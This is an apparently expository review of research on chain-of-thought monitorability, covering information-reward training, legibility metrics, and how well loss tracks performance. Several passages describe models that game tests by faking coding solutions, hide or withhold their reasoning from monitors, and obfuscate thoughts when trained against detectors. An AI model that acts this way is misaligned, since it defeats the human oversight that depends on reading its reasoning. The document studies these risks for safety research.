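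High mutual information doesn't guarantee that a person can read the chain of thought. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows that monitoring requires some mutual information, but that a monitor may still be unable to extract the information or may use it badly. That paper combined the mutual information reward with rewards for the task and for a monitor, while Anwar and colleagues use it alone in a separate training stage in their newer work.

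Most of the extra compute goes into scoring. The training algorithm already samples several chains for each prompt, but the model then has to score every output after every chain, which means 64 combinations for eight chains and 256 for sixteen.

### The least informative chains

The average reward can rise because the best chains improve while the worst stay opaque. To prevent this, Anwar and colleagues cap the rewards for each prompt at their 75th percentile. If four chains have rewards of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, the cap is 0.15 with linear interpolation, so the last chain counts as 0.15. Making that chain more informative would gain little, while improving the first three would raise the score. This focuses only mildly on the worst cases, since it covers the lower three quarters of the chains.

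### A limit on behavioral change

Training also has to keep within a limit on how far the model's outputs may depart from those of the original model after the same chain. Anwar and colleagues measure the departure by the chi-squared divergence, which is usually defined as

$$D = \sum_{o}\frac{\left(\pi(o \mid x,z) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x,z)\right)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x,z)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Suppose that after a certain chain, the original model answers A 90% of the time and B 10%. If the new model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, the divergence is $0.09/0.9 + 0.09/0.1 = 1$. Most of it comes from the answer that was originally rare. In the compression experiment, Anwar and colleagues set the limit $\epsilon$ to 0.5 or 1.

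Limiting how the outputs that follow each chain can change discourages the model from developing a private code that the formula counts as informative but a reader can't use. A limit on the overall mix of answers would have been a more natural way to preserve behavior, but it would allow such a code, because a chain could change its meaning as long as the answers balanced out across all the chains.

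The drawback of this choice is that the model can still change which chains it writes. For example, a model might split its answers evenly between two chains, one that leads to the right answer 90% of the time and another that does so only 10% of the time. Its accuracy is 50%. If it learns to write the first chain 80% of the time, its accuracy rises to 74%, although the outputs after each chain haven't changed and the divergence is zero. A shift toward the second chain would lower accuracy, and the divergence would still be zero.

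Monitorability can improve in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its chain of thought now exposes the strategy. In replacement, the model switches to a different strategy with a more informative chain of thought. A developer who wants the main task left alone would prefer revelation, but the objective doesn't favor either.

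### Separate gradients for separate tokens

The information reward and the limit act on different tokens. Anwar and colleagues use a mask that sends the gradient of the information reward only through the tokens of the chain, and the gradient of the limit only through the tokens of the output. The combined direction of training is

$$g = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\; g_{\text{info}}^{\text{chain}} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\; g_{\text{limit}}^{\text{output}}$$

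The weight $\beta$ serves the same role as $\lambda$ but changes during training. An automatic controller raises $\beta$ when the measured divergence is above the limit and lowers $\beta$ when the divergence is below it. The two gradients have equal weight at $\beta = 1$, and the limit's gradient has three quarters of the total weight at $\beta = 3$.

The mask applies the information reward only to the reasoning, so the reward can't directly train the model to choose outputs that are easy to predict. But the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, as they do with OpenAI's separately rewarded confessions, so gradients from the reasoning can still change the output. The limit corrects for this only after it happens.

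This objective has no main loss. The earlier examples added a transparency term to the main loss, which still directly penalized worse performance. Here only the limit protects performance, and it doesn't cover changes in which chains the model writes. Task accuracy therefore has to be checked by experiment.

### Recovering what compression removes

In their main experiment on this point, Anwar and colleagues first shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for length. The penalty applied only when the model got a question right on every attempt. It rose from zero for a response of median length to one for the longest.

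They then used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to rate each chain from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and legibility (whether a person can follow it). Their monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings. For example, a chain rated 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage scores 2.83.

After 200 steps of compression, they trained the model with the information reward. These are the results with the limit at 1:

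| Test | Score before compression | Score after compression | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the average score of the worst chain in four recovered slightly more, 60.8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's and Gemini 3.8 Flash's ratings of the same GPQA chains improved by almost the same amount as GPT-5.6-Luna's. Because the training questions came from GPQA, MMLU-Pro and AIME are better tests of whether the effect carries over to new material, and recovery is weaker on those two benchmarks.

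One AIME problem shows the kind of reasoning that the information reward restored. It requires counting the points where a curve meets the axis between 0 and $2\pi$, excluding both endpoints. The compressed model applied a general rule that gave ten solutions for every case of a certain kind. One of those cases has only nine because the endpoints are excluded, so the model's answer of 150 was one too high. The model trained with the information reward wrote out that case, found nine solutions, and correctly answered 149. The extra step corrected the answer and also lets a reader check the count.

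Anwar and colleagues compare their results with a straight line between the original and compressed models, and most of them fall above it. The half-compressed model is a harder standard to beat. After 100 steps of compression, it scored 3.617 on GPQA-Diamond, 3.910 on MMLU-Pro and 3.734 on AIME. Stopping there would have avoided about 44% of the drop in score on each test. The information reward avoided more of the drop on GPQA-Diamond, about the same on MMLU-Pro and clearly less on AIME.

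Stopping compression early also seems to keep most of the reduction in length. In a related test on GPQA questions, the median chain had 681 tokens in the original model, 315 after 100 steps of compression and 230 after 200, so the first 100 steps produced 81% of the reduction. A developer who has not yet compressed a model could get much of the same benefit by compressing it less, without a second training stage.

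Rewarding the model just for writing more also works in this experiment. Anwar and colleagues trained a comparison model with a reward for every token of reasoning, and they describe it as competitive here, though not in their other experiments. Compression had removed reasoning, so any reward that restores some of it is likely to help.

The focus on the least informative chains made a consistent but modest difference. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded average information instead, monitorability was lower in all 12 comparisons. From the compressed model on GPQA-Diamond, the average of the worst chain in four was 3.06 instead of 3.19. For the uncompressed model, the differences were often smaller than the standard errors. (All the scores in this comparison are lower than those in the main experiment for similar models, so only the differences within it are meaningful.)

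### Accuracy and the length of the reasoning

Accuracy rose or fell depending on which model we take as the baseline. Again with the limit at 1, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Original, then information reward | 49.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| 100 steps of compression | 46.5 | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| 200 steps of compression | 44.3 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
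| 200 steps, then information reward | 46.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 |

The information reward improved the compressed model's accuracy on all three tests, including by 5.4 points on AIME. The model trained with the reward still scores below the original, by 3.8 points on GPQA-Diamond and 13.8 on AIME. Compression had lowered the AIME score by 19 points, a large drop, though Anwar and colleagues call the harm from compression slight. The reward repaired part of that harm, as Oskin's variance floor repaired part of the damage from his crispness penalty.

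The second row is the better test of whether the reward itself hurts accuracy, because that model was uncompressed. Accuracy hardly changed. AIME has only 60 problems, so the 2.9-point gain amounts to fewer than two more problems solved.

On GPQA-Diamond, though, that model's average chain of reasoning grew from 71 sentences to 115 with the limit at 1, and to 81 with the limit at 0.5. If the sentences stayed about the same length, reasoning took about 62% more tokens per use with the looser limit and 14% more with the stricter one. By Leike's measure of inference compute, using 62% more tokens for equal accuracy is a substantial tax, even though it doesn't appear in benchmark scores.

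The added length is easier to justify after compression. In the related test on GPQA questions, the median chain grew 35%, from 230 tokens in the compressed model to 311, but was still less than half as long as in the original.

The limit on behavioral change was essential. Without it, the compressed model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 27.4%, and its average chain of thought was 1,931 tokens long, compared with 515 when the limit applied. Monitorability was also lower, so the objective failed at transparency too. An objective with no main-task loss can evidently do great harm to the main task.

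### Results in other models

Length explains much less of the benefit in a coding experiment. Anwar and colleagues started from a small model with a deliberate flaw. It usually passed the tests it could see without solving the problem, and its reasoning rarely gave this away. They then compared the information reward with a reward for length, choosing versions whose chains were about equally long:

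| Coding model | Average chain (tokens) | Problems really solved | Faked solutions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53 | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Reward for length | 233 | 26.5% | 3.9% |
| Information reward, with limit | 237 | 48.6% | 37.4% |

Longer reasoning alone accounts for about two fifths of the gain in solved problems and almost none of the gain in detection. When Anwar and colleagues swapped chains between the old and new models, they found that the improvement came mainly from better chains, which the old model could also turn into correct code. This is a case of replacement that made the model more capable than its badly flawed starting point, but calling the gain a negative tax would require a comparison with a healthy model. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining faked solutions.

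In a third setting, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of harmful requests and had monitors predict from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe. On one set, a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, while the average length of the reasoning fell from 482 to 429 tokens. More informative reasoning doesn't have to be longer, then, although the experiment capped reasoning at 500 tokens, which left the original model's reasoning little room to grow.

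Readable reasoning can still be irrelevant to the answer. To test this, Anwar and colleagues looked for passages in a chain that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. For the compressed model, the share of GPQA chains with at least one such passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9%. For a smaller model judging ethical dilemmas, it rose from 15% to 18%, while the chains became almost twice as long. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely in both cases. At most, a few more chains contain reasoning that affects the answer, and the ethical chains gained a lot of irrelevant text.

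*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces two changes to training that safeguard the chain of thought. It reports that they improved both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training, rather than with a damaged model.

### Monitorability as a by-product of reinforcement learning

A separate transparency objective might be unnecessary if training for capability made reasoning more transparent by itself. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested this in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* by training two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on tasks with checkable answers. They rewarded only the correctness and format of the answer.

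At intervals during training, they put hints into the prompts and asked a separate model to tell from the chain of thought whether the hint had affected the answer. Their score multiplies the share of affected cases that the monitor catches by the share of unaffected cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 70% scores 0.56, and one that flags everything scores zero. These are the changes in the score, averaged over the two models:

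| Training data | Best gain in first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, and the gain depended heavily on the training data. Training the larger model on science made its reasoning slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code. The early gains are somewhat inflated because they use the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

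Greater capability doesn't explain the pattern in monitorability. Capability generally rose with training, but not with training on instruction following alone, which gave the largest early gain in monitorability. Across checkpoints, capability and monitorability were positively correlated for some subjects and negatively correlated for others, and the signs differed between the models. Allowing longer reasoning during training improved performance but could reduce the gain in monitorability.

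Xiong and colleagues trace the gains mostly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers depended more on the written reasoning. A model that attends more to its prompt may simply be more likely to mention a hint in it.

Peak monitorability was higher when Xiong and colleagues trained on the other subjects first and instruction following afterward than when they left out instruction following. It was 0.639 instead of 0.542 for the larger model, and 0.566 instead of 0.420 for the smaller. The two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so some of the difference could come from the extra training.

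### Whether a weaker model can follow

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared 12 finished open models. They took reasoning chains that led to correct answers, cut them off at different points, and gave the first part to a much weaker model to complete. A model's score is the weak model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points. For example, if the weak model were right 20% of the time after a quarter of the chain, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, the score would be 52.5%.

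The idea is that writing out every step of the reasoning helps a weak reader, because only a strong model can fill the gaps left by skipped steps. The score gave some indication of how well weak monitors could check the reasoning on mathematics and logic problems, but it was less useful for questions that depended on facts.

Roytburg and colleagues say in their abstract that the chains of the best-performing and most efficient models rank lowest, but their results are more mixed. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy and ranked 11th of 12 on this score, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, ranked first, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and the score. Calculated from only the 12 models' overall ranks, it is about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance.

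Chain length separates the models more clearly. Models with short, efficient chains tended to help the weak model less, and several with long, repetitive chains helped it more. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues also found that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. Roytburg and colleagues' ranking remained similar after they adjusted for length, so length isn't the whole explanation. But a developer who shortens reasoning to cut costs risks removing steps that a weaker monitor needs.

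### Lower loss and unwritten reasoning

A more serious conflict arises in pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning looks like when asked. It found that lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the chain.

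Perplexity is the exponential of the main loss in pretraining, so this finding concerns the main task. As a model gets better at predicting text, it needs written steps for fewer problems, so a monitor that reads those steps has less information. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be harder to monitor. These models usually differ in other ways too, so a correlation across finished models can't show how much of the difference in monitorability comes from perplexity.

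OpenAI rightly calls both of its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, because they measure what a model could do, while the other studies measure what its chains of thought contain. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. According to Anwar and colleagues, for example, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a model that generally puts its reasoning into words but can withhold information when instructed to.

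These differences make the three sets of results compatible. Suppose a model receives a hard problem with a hint that the answer is C, solves it without writing any steps, and writes only "The hint points to C, and I agree." This would show Xiong and colleagues' monitor that the hint was relevant. But a weak model in Roytburg and colleagues' test would have no steps to build on, and OpenAI's test would show strong reasoning without a chain of thought. Training could therefore improve the first measure while making the other two worse.

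The models also differ greatly in size. Xiong and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters, which need written steps for most hard problems. OpenAI's conclusion is about what happens as models become more intelligent, and recent evidence from frontier models supports it. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model is less monitorable than earlier ones. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

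It isn't known whether the information reward can counter this trend. Anwar and colleagues tested how often GPT-OSS-120B followed instructions about the form of its reasoning, adjusting for chain length. Compression had raised the rate from 3.2% to 6.1%. After training with the information reward, the rate was 6.0% with the stricter limit and 7.0% with the looser one. The chains became more informative, while the model's control over their form stayed about the same.

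## Why equal test loss does not show equal performance

Many claims that a transparency objective does little harm to a model's performance are based on one number, the loss on unseen text from the same source as the training text. This in-distribution loss is an average over tokens, so it can stay the same while the model gets worse at something important. It also measures predictions on only one kind of text, so it does not show how well the model does on other kinds or after further training.

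### What an average hides

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose a transparency objective raises the loss by 1 nat on the 1% of tokens that complete a hard step of reasoning, and lowers it by 0.0101 nats on the other 99%. The average loss stays the same, but the model now gives each hard token only 37% of its former probability. An answer that needs three of these tokens becomes about 20 times less likely.

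Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, examine the same weakness for whole responses. Developers often sample many responses and keep the best one, and reinforcement learning can only reward good responses that the model sometimes produces. Either way, a good response needs enough probability to turn up within some number of attempts, $N$. Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile as

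$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution behind the training data, $\hat\pi$ is the model, and $y$ is a response that we draw from $\pi$ for the prompt $x$. This is the share of responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely, so lower is better.

Suppose model A gives every response a probability 2.7 times too low. Model B gives 90% of responses exactly the right probability but gives the other 10% a probability about 22,000 times too low. The logarithm of the ratio of the right probability to the model's probability averages 1 nat for both, so they have the same loss. At $N = 100$, though, the coverage profile is 0 for model A and 10% for model B.

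In an experiment on graph reasoning, Chen and colleagues found that the loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage was also a better predictor than the loss of whether any of $N$ attempts would succeed. However, they also prove that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss as training examples accumulate.

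### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on unseen data of the same kind. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that such models can behave very differently when conditions change.

One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 5$ and with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, so the two settings fit the first weeks equally well. But by the standard formula for this model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first setting and 30%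 with the second.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings:

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across models |
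|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

A model's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted ones. A larger classifier, pretrained on far more images, was more accurate on every test, but its accuracy still varied by 1.9 points on images with changed contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

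Language models can also have nearly equal test accuracy but behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was always between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' choices and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A model should ignore that share when the sentence makes the answer clear.

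Rudin and colleagues see the Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally good models for the same data, as a chance to pick a transparent one. That choice also determines how the model behaves on unusual inputs, which could be better or worse than the baseline's behavior, and the in-distribution loss won't show which. Results from D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers can often get better behavior under changed conditions without losing ordinary accuracy, provided that they test for it.

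### Same loss, different features

The loss depends only on the probabilities a model produces, while later training builds on its internal features. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, separated the two by pretraining models on artificial text. They had written the rules that generated the text, so they knew the lowest possible loss was 3.196 nats and could train models almost to that level.

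They trained one model normally. They trained another of the same size, 235 million parameters, with an extra objective meant to spoil its features while leaving its predictions alone. They also built a lookup table that gave the exact probabilities. For each, they trained a simple classifier on the internal features (for the table, on the probabilities themselves) to recover parts of a sentence's structure:

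| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| With the extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The extra objective raised the loss by only 0.002 nats but lowered the score on each task by about 7 points. The table had the best possible loss but the worst features. Nobody would design a transparency objective to do this damage, so the experiment shows only that an auxiliary objective can do such damage without visibly changing the main loss.

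Liu and colleagues also found that larger models had better features than smaller ones at the same loss, and that features kept improving after the loss had stopped falling. They attribute this to implicit regularization toward flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. A transparency objective could strengthen or weaken this effect. They used artificial text, and they note that models trained on real text are still far from the lowest possible loss.

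Researchers have since found similar gaps in models trained on real text. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a model with 1 billion parameters by continuing its pretraining with different objectives and selections of text. They then fine-tuned every variant and compared the results in pairs. The variant with lower perplexity before fine-tuning did worse in 62% to 67% of pairs, depending on the task, so choosing at random would have been more accurate. This is probably partly because some variants had been trained to fill in missing spans of text, which helps after fine-tuning but isn't what ordinary perplexity measures. Choosing the variant with lower perplexity on missing spans was correct in 61% to 70% of pairs. A transparency objective also changes what a model is trained to do, so perplexity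 alone could be misleading in the same way.

Longer pretraining can make a model better before fine-tuning but worse after it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The later version was better before instruction tuning but more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks afterward. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did not show this reversal at up to 3 trillion tokens. In smaller models, they found that weight changes of the same size did more damage after longer pretraining.

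Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that matters more directly for auxiliary losses, because weight decay, like an auxiliary loss, acts on the weights throughout training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with different amounts of weight decay. The usual setting of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.609 and a setting of 0.3 gave 2.621, but the model trained at 0.3 did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The model trained at 1.0 also did better on these tasks than the one trained at 0.1, although its loss was 2.706.

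Loss is still a useful guide. Han and colleagues report that models with lower loss tended to do better. According to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), models that reach a similar loss on the same pretraining data also have similar losses on many downstream tasks, even if their architectures differ. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that all seven of its modified models beat the baseline on average accuracy, although their order by loss didn't quite match their order by accuracy. A much higher loss is therefore a bad sign, but a nearly equal loss is weaker evidence of equal performance, especially if developers will fine-tune the model or use it on unfamiliar inputs.

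### When the two kinds of accuracy move in opposite directions

Auxiliary information can raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on unfamiliar data, or the reverse. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested this with satellite data on two tasks. The first was to recognize cropland, with location and vegetation data as the auxiliary information. Its training examples came from Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and its out-of-distribution test from Indiana and Kentucky. The second was to classify land cover in Africa after training on examples from elsewhere, with climate data as the auxiliary information.

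They used this information in two ways. They either gave it to the model as extra input or pretrained the model to predict it as an extra output. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Use of the auxiliary information | Cropland, familiar | Cropland, new | Land cover, familiar | Land cover, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 90.3 | 75.9 | 58.3 |
| As input | 95.3 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 54.8 |
| As output | 95.1 | 91.6 | 72.5 | 61.0 |

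As input, the information helped slightly in familiar regions and hurt in new ones. As output, it lowered accuracy on familiar land cover by 3.4 points and raised it in Africa by 2.7. Someone who tested only familiar regions would call this a cost, and someone who tested only Africa would call it a gain. (The results for new regions are averages of five trials, with uncertainties of up to 4 points.)

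An extra input can cause errors in a new place because its values there may fall far outside the training range. If the model's weight on an input is wrong by 0.1 and the input never exceeds 1 in training, the error is at most 0.1. If the input reaches 20 in a new region, the error grows to 2. For cropland, the location coordinates caused the failure. With vegetation data as the only extra input, accuracy was about the same as the baseline's in familiar states and 1.5 points higher in new ones.

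Concept labels resemble an extra output in that the model has to predict them. But a model with a concept layer also bases its answer on those predictions, so it may be misled if a concept goes with different answers in a new setting. Xie and colleagues found the benefit in Africa after including unlabeled African data in pretraining. In a smaller test, pretraining without that data brought no improvement there. So a transparency objective that uses only the ordinary training text might not bring a similar gain.

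Xie and colleagues also tried both uses of auxiliary information on celebrity photographs, and both raised accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Researchers have to measure the direction of the effect for each objective. Oskin's decorrelation penalty, for example, has not yet been tested out of distribution.

### The price of a small gap

The compute needed to close a small gap depends partly on how much of the loss is reducible. The rest would remain even for a perfect model, which can't know how a sentence will continue. Suppose the reducible part is 1.0 nat and falls with training compute $C$ as $C^{-0.05}$. If a transparency objective raises it to 1.02, the compute needed to get back to 1.0 grows by a factor of

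$$\left(\frac{1.02}{1.00}\right)^{1/0.05} = 1.02^{20} \approx 1.49$$

Closing the gap of 0.02 nats, about 2% in perplexity, therefore takes 49% more compute. The exponent is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. The same gap takes 22% more compute if the exponent is −0.1, or if the exponent is −0.05 but the reducible loss is 2.0 nats. Anyone who reports a gap in loss should fit the exponent and reducible loss for their own models and state the gap in compute as well.

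### Noise between training runs

Two runs of the same training procedure rarely end at exactly the same loss. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.014$$

A gap of 0.02 is then 1.4 standard deviations. Two identical methods would differ by at least that much in about 16% of comparisons, so the gap is weak evidence that the auxiliary objective hurts the main task.

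The figure of 0.01 is realistic for small models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model. It was 0.0076 when they varied only the starting weights and 0.0072 when they varied only the order of the data, so giving two models the same data order removes little of the noise. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the standard deviation for 80-million-parameter models was at most 0.01 on fresh text but reached 0.06 on one test set when the training text repeated 32 times. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten runs at each of five model sizes and describes training as largely stable, with some exceptions.

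Because pretraining is expensive, many studies train each model once. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives this reason and instead estimates the noise by repeating the last 10% of one run with three sets of data. The average over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the three versions. But they shared the first 90% of their training, so this probably underestimates the difference between separate runs.

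The error bars usually reported with a benchmark score show how much the score might change with a different sample of questions, not how much it might change if the model were trained again. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as those error bars. When a model chooses its words at random, its score on a small test can also vary between attempts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points when the same models took small mathematics tests repeatedly.

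Some tests are also much noisier than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a method that trains a model on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. The method raised scores on a set of downstream tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, the grammar test that Oskin also used, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the baseline's score varied by 1.6 points. Oskin's models are much smaller, but his one-point advantage on BLiMP comes from single runs and could easily be noise.

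### Showing that two models are equivalent

With noise this large, a study can easily miss a real difference, especially if it has few runs. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore not evidence of equal performance.

An equivalence test requires evidence that two models perform about equally. Before training, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the models and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If they want to show only that the transparent model isn't worse, they just need to check that the interval's upper limit is below the margin.

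The three possible results below assume a margin of 0.02 nats and a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. If each model is trained only once, that standard deviation has to come from earlier experiments.

| Runs of each model | Measured increase in loss | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | −0.018 to 0.028 | No | Not shown |
| 5 | 0.005 | −0.007 to 0.017 | No | Yes |
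| 20 | 0.008 | 0.003 to 0.013 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary significance test gives the same result for one run as for five, but only the set of five supports a claim of equal performance. With 20 runs, there is a real drop in performance, but it is smaller than the researchers had decided would matter.

The equivalence margin should be set before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it can be chosen to fit them. It should also reflect a difference that matters in practice, such as the extra compute a method needs. In the illustrative case above, a method that needs 49% more compute would count as equivalent under a margin of 0.02 nats. Limiting the extra compute to 10% requires a margin of about 0.005 nats. If the true difference is zero and the standard deviation between runs is 0.01 nats, about 75 runs of each model are needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.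 With a standard deviation of 0.002 nats, about three are enough, so it's worth measuring the noise before deciding how many models to train.

### Comparisons that favor the transparent model

More runs don't fix an unfair comparison. The simplest mistake is to report the total loss, which includes the auxiliary term. Suppose an ordinary model has a main loss of 2.50 and an auxiliary loss of 1.0, and a transparent one has 2.53 and 0.2. If the auxiliary loss is weighted by $\lambda = 0.1$, the total is 2.60 for the ordinary model and 2.55 for the transparent one. The transparent model's total loss is 0.05 lower even though its main loss is 0.03 higher.

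Uneven tuning is harder to spot. Researchers might try ten values of $\lambda$ and keep the best, but train the baseline only once. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.01 nats, the best of the ten will by chance look 0.015 nats better than the baseline on average, even if $\lambda$ has no effect.

The baseline may also be poorly tuned. Han and colleagues found that the usual weight decay of 0.1 didn't give the lowest pretraining loss in four of their five groups of models. An auxiliary loss that also regularizes the model could therefore beat a poorly tuned baseline without beating one with well-tuned weight decay.

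Choosing $\lambda$ on the test set adds a further bias, because the value that scores best may only suit those particular questions. A separate validation set removes that bias but not the effect of a lucky training run. Such a run produces a slightly better model, which will do well on new questions too. To measure the method's average performance, researchers have to fix $\lambda$ and then retrain with new seeds.

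Extra resources can produce a gain that has nothing to do with transparency. A concept layer adds parameters, and an auxiliary loss often adds compute. Concept labels can also add information, which is easier to overlook. If a much larger model writes the labels, as in the work of Madsen and colleagues, some of its knowledge can pass to the smaller model. A suitable control would be a model that learns to predict the same labels through a head that the researchers discard after training. If it improves as much as the model with the concept layer, the labels explain the gain. Comparing Steerling-8B with other open models can't replace such a control.

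### Scores that improve without better understanding

Transparency scores can also mislead, because once training optimizes a score, it can rise without anyone understanding the model better. Oskin classifies the collapse of his units under the crispness penalty as specification gaming, which means satisfying a measure in a way that defeats its purpose.

The variance floor that fixed the collapse made part of the legibility test a training objective. A good result on a test proves less the more training optimizes for that test. Better evidence comes from measures that training never used, such as whether people can predict the model's behavior on new inputs, or whether changing a unit has the effect its description implies.

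### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Some researchers think that developers should never use interpretability tools as part of a training objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes thoughts better and partly makes bad ones harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that a developer may train on a model's output, but never on how the model arrived at it or on what a tool reveals about that, because the developer needs the tool to find out when the model is misbehaving.

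Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees with them about the straightforward version in language models, unless tools someday become good enough to detect any bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks a different arrangement, like the one in the human brain, could avoid the most direct form of the problem. On his account, people feel rewarded merely by believing that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward system must somehow read their beliefs. That reward changes what people want but doesn't directly change what they believe, so nothing trains the beliefs to become harder to read.

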